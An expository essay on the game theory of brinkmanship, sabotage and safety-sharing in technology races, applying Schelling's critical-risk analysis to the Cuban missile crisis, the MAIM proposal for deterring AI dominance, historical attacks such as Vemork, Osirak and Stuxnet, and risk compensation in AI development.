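### A threat that leaves something to chance

Neither side in a nuclear crisis would choose all-out war, so a threat to start one over a small dispute isn't credible. But a limited war or a military alert makes false alarms, panic and misjudgment more likely, and any of these could start an all-out war by accident. A side can credibly threaten to create that risk.

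Schelling compares the brink to a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff. The slope gets steeper towards the bottom, and nobody can tell exactly how likely the next step is to cause a fall. Someone who walks down it while roped to an adversary endangers both of them.

In his idealised version, one side sets up a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. Each spin has a small, known chance of starting a war, and the wheel stops only if the adversary complies. A box certain to start a war on the first day would be useless, because the adversary would have no time to comply. If the risk were 1% a week, an adversary that held out for ten weeks would expose both sides to a total risk of about 10%.

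In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists four other ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can irrevocably commit itself to acting, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Schelling warns that keeping an enemy guessing about one's choice isn't enough, because the enemy may correctly guess that one would rather do nothing.

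### Critical risk

A side in a crisis can concede, which is worth L, or hold out at a total risk r of disaster. If it is sure its rival will give way unless a disaster happens first, holding out is worth (1 − r)W − rD. The side's critical risk is the highest r it would accept to win instead of conceding. This equals enmity, (W − L)/(W + D), so with W = 10 and L = 0 it is 50% if D = 10 and 10% if D = 90. Schelling derives a special case, in which a victim gains 1 by defying a threat but loses X if the threatener carries it out. The threat works only if the chance of punishment is above 1/(1 + X), which is 10% when X = 9.

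*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) uses the term "critical risk" for a different decision. A state must either launch a nuclear attack or wait, and if it waits, its enemy may attack first. Its critical risk is the chance of an enemy attack at which the two choices are equally good. The formula is the same if W is the value of peace, L the value of striking first and −D the value of being struck.

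Ellsberg wanted both superpowers to have a high critical risk, so that an ambiguous warning would not lead either to attack. He therefore doubted that the United States should put vulnerable missiles in Europe. They would make an American first strike more damaging, which would give the Soviet Union more to fear from waiting. But in a contest of nerves, a side with a high critical risk will hold out longer.

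### Why uncertainty about resolve is dangerous

In a simple example, two states take turns to escalate or yield. The first escalation carries a 5% risk of disaster, the second 10%, the third 15% and so on. The state that moves first has a critical risk of 12%, and its rival has one of 32%. The first state would therefore never take the 15% step, even to win. If both states know each other's critical risk, the rival would answer a first escalation by taking the 10% step, and would win. The first state foresees this, so it yields at once and nobody runs any risk.

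Now suppose each side knows its own D but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 90. Both have W = 10 and L = 0, and the hazard accumulates until one of them yields. A side that holds out slightly longer gains 10 if its rival yields in that time and loses D if there is a disaster. It should yield once its rival is less than D/10 times as likely to yield as a disaster is to happen. In the equilibrium where both sides follow the same plan, each side yields when the cumulative hazard reaches 10/D − 1/9. The table converts that hazard into a probability.

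| Shared loss, D | Critical risk | Total risk at which the side yields |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 0% |
| 45 | 18% | 11% |
| 20 | 33% | 32% |
| 10 | 50% | 59% |

A side with D = 45 facing one with D = 20 yields when the total risk reaches 11%. Both sides have then run an 11% risk, although the winner was prepared to go to 32%. The crisis therefore resembles an auction in which both bidders pay the lower bid, unlike the all-pay auction described earlier, in which each pays its own.

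A side with D = 10 would hold out until the total risk reached 59%, even though its critical risk is 50%. This makes sense because at the start it expects its rival to yield much sooner, and once it has survived the earlier danger, only the remaining danger matters to its decision.

Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of disaster is about 9%. If each side knew the other's D, the less resolute one could yield at the start and avoid this risk entirely. If the disaster were worse, with D anywhere between 0 and 900, the chance of it happening would fall to about 1%.

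Escalating faster doesn't change the total risk in this example, because if the hazard builds up twice as quickly, each side yields in half the time. The economist Barry Nalebuff subtitled his 1986 article on brinkmanship "The Neutrality of Escalation". In practice, speed could still matter, because a side needs time to understand what is happening and to yield.

The political scientist Robert Powell studied crises of this kind in a 1988 article and a 1990 book, in which each side is uncertain about the other's resolve. His later work adds military strength, which standard accounts of brinkmanship mostly leave out. In the model from *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015), a challenger that uses more force is more likely to win the fighting but also raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more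 resolute side. The 2025 article *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* also models a conventional war that could become nuclear by accident.

These models assume that leaders weigh costs and benefits calmly. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott object that emotions add an element of chance that such calculations miss. A frightened leader might yield earlier than the models predict, and a humiliated one much later. This makes it much harder to predict how far a particular leader will go, but it strengthens the argument that neither side fully controls the danger.

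### Gambling when only the gambler is ruined

Economists also study contests in which each competitor chooses how much to gamble but can ruin only itself. In Hans Hvide's 2002 model, workers competing for a promotion choose how hard to work and how risky a method to use. If the best result wins, they take large risks and make little effort, because effort matters less when luck decides the outcome. Hvide suggests instead rewarding the worker whose result is closest to a moderate target.

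Christian Seel and Philipp Strack (2013) model competitors who gamble in private until they choose to stop or go bankrupt. Whoever ends with the most money wins. Suppose two fund managers each start with 100, can make only fair bets, and care only about winning. If one refuses to bet, the other can win 99% of the time by making bets that give a 99% chance of ending with 101 and a 1% chance of ending with nothing. In equilibrium, each manager bets in a way that makes their final amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200.

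When two fund managers compete for a prize and one goes bankrupt, the other wins it, so neither can frighten the other by taking risks. A reckless manager's rival may even hope that the betting continues. In brinkmanship, one side's recklessness puts pressure on the other only because both would suffer the disaster.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. The blockade could stop further deliveries but couldn't remove the missiles already on the island, so much of the pressure came from the danger that the confrontation would escalate out of control.

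On 27 October, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. These incidents fit Schelling's account well, because neither government had chosen them and either could have led to war. The next day, the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, and the immediate danger fell sharply.

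The outcome fits less well, because neither side won outright. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Concessions like these lower critical risk, just as a consolation for the loser of a race lowers enmity.

According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy said that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis seemed to him between one in three and even. If he was really willing to run a one-in-three risk, and nuclear war was vastly worse than winning was good, then conceding must have seemed about a third as bad as nuclear war, which is hard to believe. His estimate may have been a loose impression, or he may have expected to be able to back down before the danger peaked. The peaceful ending doesn't settle the question. Schelling points out that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is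 safe, and a one-in-three risk of war still ends peacefully two times out of three.

Another explanation is that Khrushchev may have yielded because he expected to lose Cuba, since the United States had far stronger conventional forces around the island and could have invaded. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary by threatening limited conventional success if, among other conditions, it can win on the ground without escalating further than it wants to. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a confrontation can create danger beyond either side's control, but weaker evidence that the more resolute side wins.

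The Cuban missile crisis may also have been a poor guide to later crises. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, recalls that in 1964 the United States began pressuring North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Some officials may have taken Cuba as their model, but the pressure failed.

### Yielding and dropping out

When Khrushchev yielded, he removed most of the danger to his own country. A company that drops out of a technology race may remove very little, because its rival's project is still running. The formula for critical risk therefore needs another term. Let f be the fraction of the danger that remains after a contestant drops out. Dropping out is then worth L − fr(L + D), and the contestant's critical risk becomes

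(W − L)/(W + D − f(L + D)).

| Danger left after dropping out (W = 10, L = 0) | Critical risk, D = 90 | Critical risk, D = 990 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Half | 18% | 2% |
| Nine tenths | 53% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

If all the danger remains after a contestant drops out, D disappears from the formula and the contestant would accept any risk short of certain disaster. This is the case behind Tan's claim that a shared disaster doesn't restrain a race the way mutually assured destruction is thought to restrain nuclear powers. But if dropping out removed even a tenth of the danger, the severity of the disaster would matter a great deal.

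A company could in principle use brinkmanship in a race by cutting corners until its rival dropped out. Schelling notes that such a threat may go wrong before the victim can comply. For example, a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun may crash before the hitchhiker does so. A company that makes this kind of threat in a race runs a similar risk if the danger remains after its rival drops out.

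Suppose both companies have W = 10, L = 0 and D = 90, and that half the danger would remain after one dropped out. The threatened company gives in only if the risk is above 18%. The company making the threat gains only if the remaining danger is below 10%, so the original risk must be below 20%. Threatening a risk between 18% and 20% would therefore work. If more than about 53% of the danger remained, no threat could make the rival drop out and also leave the threatener better off. So brinkmanship seems a poor strategy for a company whose own technology would stay almost as dangerous after it had won.

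The analogy is closer between states, because a state can threaten war as well as threaten to race. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger from artificial general intelligence comes during a long period before it arrives, when states are deeply uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and intentions. This is similar to the uncertainty about resolve that makes a crisis dangerous, but it is harder to reduce, since a state may not know how capable its own systems will soon be.

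James Fearon argues in the same collection that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to one another even if one of them had this technology. A state could not test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence in realistic conditions, and its opponent could use decoys, isolate its computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the race can still deter an invasion, so it has less reason to run a high risk to avoid defeat. With D = 90, its critical risk would be 100% if defeat were as bad as the disaster, but 20% if its nuclear weapons limited the harm from defeat to 10.

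But stability also depends on what leaders believe, as Mueller argued. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument would then calm a crisis only if leaders on both sides accepted it. Threats to attack a rival's AI project are closer to Schelling's kind of brinkmanship than racing is, because the threatened state could end the danger by giving up the project.

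## Sabotage and threats to disable a rival's project

A contestant can also improve its chances by slowing a rival down. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that lowers a rival's chance of winning. One of its examples is John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s. He paid salesmen to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed.

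### Sabotage in ordinary contests

Much of the early work on sabotage concerned employees competing for promotion. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) found that when pay depends on how workers compare with one another, narrowing the gap between high and low pay reduces uncooperative behaviour. In laboratory experiments reviewed by Chowdhury and Gürtler, sabotage likewise rose with the gap between prizes. In a technology race, the gap is between winning and losing, W − L, and it also drives corner-cutting, so a consolation prize for the loser should discourage both corner-cutting and sabotage.

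Sabotage also helps contestants who had nothing to do with it. Suppose five equal contestants compete for a prize of 10, so that each expects 2 before costs. If one of them knocks out a rival, the remaining four each expect 2.5. The saboteur gains 0.5, and so does each of the three bystanders, without spending anything on the sabotage. With only two contestants, the saboteur would gain 5 and there would be no bystanders to benefit. For this reason, *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) describes sabotage as a "small number" phenomenon.

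The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. In one experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, the number of contestants made no difference to the amount of sabotage. But each act of sabotage hurt all of the saboteur's rivals, so no bystanders could benefit.

With three or more contestants, saboteurs usually target the strongest. In experiments with three players, whoever was leading before the final round faced more sabotage from the others, and players who expected this worked less hard early on. In a dangerous race, fear of sabotage might therefore slow the leader down. It might also prompt the leader to hide its progress, which would make the danger harder to see.

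### When the rival's project endangers everyone

If a rival's project could cause a disaster, a contestant might attack it even with no hope of winning. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a technology that carries a risk r. A state that does nothing expects (1 − r)L − rD. If it attacks and succeeds, nobody deploys the technology and the state gets 0. Let q be the chance that the attack succeeds, and K its cost, including any retaliation or wider war. Attacking is worthwhile if

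q(rD − (1 − r)L) > K.

The table uses q = 0.5, D = 50 and K = 5.

| Payoff if the rival wins safely | Rival's risk | Expected gain from attacking, before its cost | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = −5 | 0 | 2.5 | No |
| L = −5 | 0.2 | 7 | Yes |
| L = −20 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| L = −20 | 0.2 | 13 | Yes |

At L = −5, the rival can avoid an attack by keeping its risk below about 11%, so the threat gives it a reason to be careful. At L = −20, the state would attack even a perfectly safe project, so the threat gives the rival a reason to abandon or hide the project but not to make it safer.

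The threat can encourage care only when K/q, the cost of an attack divided by its chance of success, lies between the rival's loss from being beaten by a safe project and its loss from a disaster, D. Here K/q is 10. The rival will leave a perfectly safe project alone only if its loss from being beaten is less than K/q. It will attack a project certain to cause a disaster only if D is greater than K/q.

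Making an attack easier can therefore weaken the rival's incentive to be safe. If secrecy lowered K to 2, K/q would fall to 4, and at L = −5 the state would attack even the safe project. If instead L = −20 and better defences cut q to 0.2, K/q would rise to 25, and the state would attack only if the risk were above about 17%.

The severity of the disaster matters here, unlike in Tan's comparison, because an attack might prevent the disaster. With L = −5, if D rose from 50 to 200, the rival would have to keep its risk below 2.6% instead of 11% to avoid an attack.

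The state also has to be able to see how careful its rival is. Suppose it knows that the risk is either 0 or 0.2 but can't tell which, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it's 0.2. It expects to gain 5.2 from attacking, so it attacks even if the rival has taken every precaution.

An attacker with its own project may have reason to attack even a safe rival. If disabling the rival's project would let the attacker win safely and collect W = 10, it would expect to gain 7.5 by attacking a safe project when L = −5. A threat to punish recklessness is therefore more useful when it comes from a state that is itself holding back.

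Stopping a reckless project also benefits every other threatened state, so each would rather leave the job to someone else. At L = −5 and r = 0.2, an attacker gains 2 after costs, while a bystander gains 7. Suppose several states face this choice without coordinating, and each attacks with the same probability. In equilibrium, the chance that any of them stops the project is 50% with one threatened state, 49% with two and 34% with five. (This assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently and that only the attacker pays for its attack.)

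### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using threats of sabotage to prevent any state from gaining sole control of superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. But under MAIM, the rivals act first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

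*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals completely, and might also lose control of the system. In the strike condition, these two dangers make L very negative and r high. If L is that low, rivals would attack even a project they believed was safe. MAIM is therefore mainly a threat against building superintelligence alone, and would do much less to reward a state for building it carefully.

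In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain such an advantage, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, states have less reason to attack, but a threat to attack would be better at rewarding precaution, because states could tolerate losing to a safe rival.

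### Whether states could see a dangerous project

MAIM requires states to know roughly how far their rivals have progressed. Jason Ross Arnold objects that outsiders can't observe AI development well and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both dangers are real but say the race creates them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They recommend inspections and other ways to verify what a rival is doing, and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to agree to these checks.

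Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that a frightened state might attack even without a doctrine that calls for it. But the benefits they claim for MAIM depend heavily on inspections that states have not yet agreed to. Until they agree, a state knows that revealing its progress may help a rival choose when to attack. States would accept inspections more readily if inspectors could confirm that a project was harmless without revealing its vulnerabilities.

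### Whether states could disable it

Current AI projects look vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they depend on enormous data centres that states can't easily put underground, on fragile supply chains for chips, and on companies with lax security. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and money, and a competitor that did so would fall behind.

*Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM also depends on there being a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and on the interruption preventing smarter-than-human AI. Preventing it is harder than destroying computers, because the researchers would still know what they had learned.

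Projects may also become better protected. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attack and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the cost of protection answers this well for the next few years but less well after that, though they intend MAIM only to hold off the danger until states can agree on something more stable.

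A project may be worth attempting even if a rival could sabotage it. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat may not deter it. Suppose success is worth 10 to a state, the project costs 3, and an attack would have a 50% chance of stopping it. Going ahead is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average, compared with 0 for giving up. The threat would deter the state only if the attack had a better than 70% chance of success.

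Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if the state went ahead, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. But if spending another 2 on protection cut the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 20%, going ahead would be worth 3, so the state would pay. They add that a state would reveal its intentions if it protected its project and refused to negotiate, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. That may be true, but by then an attack would be harder and probably more violent.

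### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research autonomously, as the trigger. In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis objects that recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion would take months or years by most projections, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it proved too fast. They also say that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

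The comparison is only partly convincing. Outsiders might not notice when a company's AI systems took over the last part of its research, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid failed. Hendrycks and Khoja define recursion as fully autonomous research, not research in which AI assists people. A developer could move gradually from assisted to autonomous research, and no single step might seem worth a war, so a vague threat would be easy to test.

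Drawing the line earlier would give states more time to respond, but it would also forbid more harmless work. If the risk at that stage was low, states might be unwilling to attack a rival that crossed the line.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

MAIM's defenders want states to begin with mild interference, signal their objections and move to more destructive attacks only if a rival persists. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. They also argue that MAIM could prevent outright war, which a country such as Russia might consider if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

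This is a reasonable argument for limited sabotage over full-scale war, but the target might not know that the sabotage was limited. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent. That applies to the decision to start a project, but after an attack the victim may still blame the wrong state or mistake interference with its computers for the start of a larger war.

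In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how a state could prevent attacks on its own AI project. It can protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for example by offering to share the technology. In the strike condition, protection lowers q, the threat of retaliation raises K, and sharing raises L.

Mueller points out that retaliation is a poor deterrent against covert attacks. Protection conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Sharing seems the best of the three for everyone else, because it makes a safe project less threatening without making a reckless one harder to stop. With q = 0.5 and K = 5, a promise to share that improved L from −20 to −5 would remove the reason to attack a safe project. But rivals would have to believe the promise, and Hendrycks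 and Khoja think Russia, for example, would not believe American assurances.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an online essay, claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium. This can't be true in general, because any game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, though players may have to choose at random. The essay's concern that uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely is more serious. In the example with several threatened states, attacks are part of the equilibrium.

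### Using sabotage to enforce an agreement

The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, advocates a temporary pause in frontier AI research by China and the United States, as Semafor reported. In the plan's scenario, the two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that neither is breaking the ban. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after about a decade of work on making it safe, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. Fudenberg and Koh group this plan with MAIM because both would sustain cooperation partly by threatening a rival's data centres.

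An agreement makes threats to disable a rival's project more useful, because both sides know what they have promised and inspectors can look for specific breaches. A state that keeps to the agreement also shows that it isn't attacking merely to win.

Fudenberg and Koh's own model contains no sabotage, and at a hazard of 0.3 a year the threat of a race isn't enough to sustain pacing. We can add sabotage to their example. If a firm raced while its rival kept pacing, its profits would be worth 0.56, compared with 0.40 if both paced. An immediate attack with more than a 28% chance of wiping out the racing firm's profits would make racing unprofitable. The threat could therefore sustain pacing where the firms' fear of disaster would not, provided the rival was willing to carry it out. (Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between China and the United States,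 where such an attack is easier to imagine.)

### Vemork, Osirak and Stuxnet

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, most often nuclear ones.

| Attack | Immediate damage | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, Norway, 1943 | Norwegian commandos destroyed about 500 kg of heavy water and the equipment that made it | A few months of production | Germany repaired the plant, then gave it up after an American bombing raid that November |
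| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor before it began operating | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but the effect on its path to a bomb is disputed | Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009–2010 | Malicious software damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Estimates range from almost nothing to about two years | Iran replaced the machines and later installed thousands more |

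The Allies attacked Vemork because German scientists wanted heavy water for a reactor, which could have been a step towards a bomb. In February 1944, saboteurs also sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water to Germany, killing civilians on board. Together the attacks seriously damaged German reactor research. But the Allies didn't know that German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war. The case is good evidence that repeated sabotage can disable a project, and it also shows that a state can badly misjudge what its rival is trying to do.

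Israel's attack on Osirak is more troubling for MAIM because it may have led Iraq to replace a visible project with a hidden one. Some historians doubt that Iraq could have used the reactor to make a bomb without the French technicians or international inspectors noticing. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into nuclear weapons, and outsiders didn't discover how far the programme had got until after the 1991 Gulf War. He might have done this anyway, so we can't attribute all of it to the attack.

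Most experts attribute Stuxnet to Israel and the United States, though neither government has acknowledged it. It destroyed centrifuges but did less damage to Iran's nuclear programme as a whole. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing through 2010, and Iran put more effort into its own cyberattacks. It accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, but probably more because of economic sanctions and years of negotiation than because of the lost centrifuges.

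None of these attacks started a new war, but they are weak evidence of whether nuclear powers could control escalation. Germany was already fighting the Allies, Iraq was busy fighting Iran, and Iran could not be certain at first who had attacked it. None of the three had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

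The strike condition assumed that a successful attack ends the project for good, but Germany, Iraq and Iran all continued their projects in some form. With L = −5 and r = 0.2, ending the project is worth 14 to the attacker. If the target instead always rebuilds, and the extra time for safety research lowers the risk to 0.05, a successful attack is worth 6.75. With an even chance of success, the attacker expects to gain about 3.4, which is less than the 5 it spends on the attack. If the target rebuilds in secret and in a hurry, and the risk rises to 0.3, a successful attack leaves the attacker worse off than doing nothing.

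## Sharing safety techniques with a rival

A contestant that fears its rival's carelessness can also try to make the rival's project safer. In the earlier illustration with D = 5, two contestants each take a risk of 0.5, each wins half the time, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose one of them has a technique that would cut its rival's risk to 0.25 without changing the rival's speed. If it shares the technique, the chance of a disaster caused by the rival falls from 25% to 12.5%. This reduces the sharer's expected loss by 0.125 × 5 = 0.625 and leaves its chance of winning the same.

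In general, the gift is worth

(chance that the rival wins) × (reduction in the rival's risk) × (L + D)

to the giver. The last term is L + D because the giver exchanges a disaster for an ordinary defeat. If defeat were as bad as the disaster, the giver would gain nothing. If every project could cause a disaster, the gift in this example would be worth 1.25, because a rival's accident could also destroy a prize that the giver had won.

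All of this depends on the rival using the technique to be safer. It might use it to go faster instead.

### How competitors turn safety into speed

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe study this problem in their safety-performance trade-off model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to make many AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Every company learns the method, but a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as ever.

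In the model, a curve gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. The discovery raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But competition gives companies a reason to move along the curve to higher performance and lower safety. This is the risk compensation described earlier, which usually cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition can cancel all of the discovery's safety benefit.

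The exception is a company that has reached its performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. It can't turn extra safety into performance, so any safety improvement reduces its risk. A company that cares little about safety is probably near this boundary already. A more careful company can still increase its performance, so only a large safety improvement is certain to reduce its risk. Sharing a new technique may therefore do more good if the recipient is reckless than if it is moderately careful.

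### A safer technique that makes disaster likelier

We can see how this works by adding a safety technique to the illustration. Let c be the amount of corner-cutting, from 0 to 1. Without the technique, the risk of disaster is c. With it, the risk is only r = θc, where θ is below 1. Speed is still x·exp(kc), which we can rewrite as x·exp((k/θ)r). Each unit of risk now buys more speed, as if k had risen to k/θ. If both contestants have the technique, the earlier condition for the best risk becomes

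1 − r = θn(W + D)/((n − 1)kW).

With n = 2, W = 10, D = 5 and k = 6, this simplifies to r = 1 − θ/2. The contestants' level of corner-cutting is c = r/θ = 1/θ − 1/2, which reaches its maximum of 1 when θ is two thirds. At lower values of θ, c stays at 1, so the risk is θ.

| θ (both have the technique) | Corner-cutting | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no technique) | 0.5 | 50% | −1.25 |
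| 0.8 | 0.75 | 60% | −2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 67% | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | −1.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 1 |

A technique that makes every shortcut a fifth less dangerous raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. Both contestants speed up equally, so neither gains from going faster. The technique makes people safer only if it removes more than half the danger.

The simplest formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives the same chances of disaster for two teams with μ = e = 1, since s becomes θμ/(en). But both models assume that speed depends on corner-cutting in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation says a safety improvement can raise total risk only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular rule decides the winner. It considers this highly unlikely in practice.

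To find out how much the assumption matters, let speed be x·exp(g(c)), where g can be any increasing function. The condition for the best risk is then

r/(1 − r) = c·g′(c) × (n − 1)W/(n(W + D)).

The term c·g′(c) measures how much speed a contestant gains by increasing its corner-cutting by a given percentage. A better technique leads contestants to cut more corners. Disaster becomes more likely if c·g′(c) grows as they do so, and less likely if it shrinks. In the illustration the term is 6c, so it grows. If speed were instead proportional to c³, the term would always be 3, and the chance of disaster would stay at 50% until θ fell below 0.5.

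If later shortcuts save much less time than the first ones, as seems likely, sharing a safety technique will lower the total risk, but by less than if nobody sped up in response.

Some techniques remove dangers that don't depend on how much developers rush. Suppose that, besides the danger from cutting corners, every project has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster however carefully its developers worked. In the illustration, the total chance of disaster would be 60%. A technique that removed the flaw from both projects would lower it to 50%, the danger from cutting corners alone, because neither contestant would cut more corners in response.

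### A smaller offset in Gan's model

Gan finds that laboratories race faster when safety research improves, but that this cancels only part of the gain in safety. If safety research became twice as productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 44%, or to 32% if the laboratories kept to their original speed. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

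The offset is smaller partly because the laboratories in Gan's model gain less from speeding up. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. At double the productivity, the laboratories put as much computing power as they can into research, but the takeoff period shrinks only from 18 months to a little under 15.

Their reason for waiting also hardly changes at first. A month of delay yields more safety knowledge, but less danger remains for that knowledge to reduce. At 50% research, a 10% increase in productivity lowers the value of a month's delay by only about 2%. These figures depend on an invented scenario, so they are better evidence that a partial offset is possible than of how large it would be in practice.

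### Whether the owner of a technique would share it

In the illustration, a contestant that has the technique does better by not sharing it. The table compares sharing with not sharing when the rival knows about the technique and adjusts its own effort and risk.

| θ | Chance of disaster if one side keeps it | Owner's payoff | Rival's payoff | Chance of disaster if both have it | Payoff for each |
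|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51% | −0.55 | −1.92 | 60% | −2 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2.46 | −1.67 | 50% | −1.25 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 6.58 | −0.81 | 20% | 1 |

A technique that makes shortcuts less dangerous is a competitive advantage, because its owner can go faster at the same risk. A rival without it is less likely to win and competes less hard. Sharing the technique makes the rival a stronger competitor. In all three cases, sharing also raises the chance of disaster, because the safer side no longer wins most of the time.

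The owner would even prefer not to share a technique that removed the hidden flaw. Its expected payoff would be −1.25 if it shared the technique and −0.80 if it didn't, although sharing would lower the chance of disaster from 51% to 50%. The gain of 0.625 at the start of this section is therefore most realistic late in a race, when both sides have already committed their money and can't change their speed.

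If sharing with everyone can backfire, an outsider might prefer to help only the safest contestant. In a related model, each competitor divides its spending between safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidies for safety-conscious competitors don't reliably make the race safer if their rivals care nearly as much about safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises the model.

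### Help in exchange for restraint

A leader could share its knowledge on condition that its rival gives up the dangerous work. The rival then couldn't use the help to speed up that work without breaking the agreement. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a bargain between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy safely and checks that they aren't making weapons.

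In each period, either state can pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which is immediately useful, and may also cause a failure that harms both states. One future discovery will be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic balance, but nobody knows in advance which one. In every period after that discovery, the state that made it benefits and the other state loses.

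Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does research, the pact ends for good and both go back to racing or whatever else they would have done without it. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only the leader is experimenting and it hands over technology it has already tested.

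Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep the pact when the lead is two discoveries. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing.

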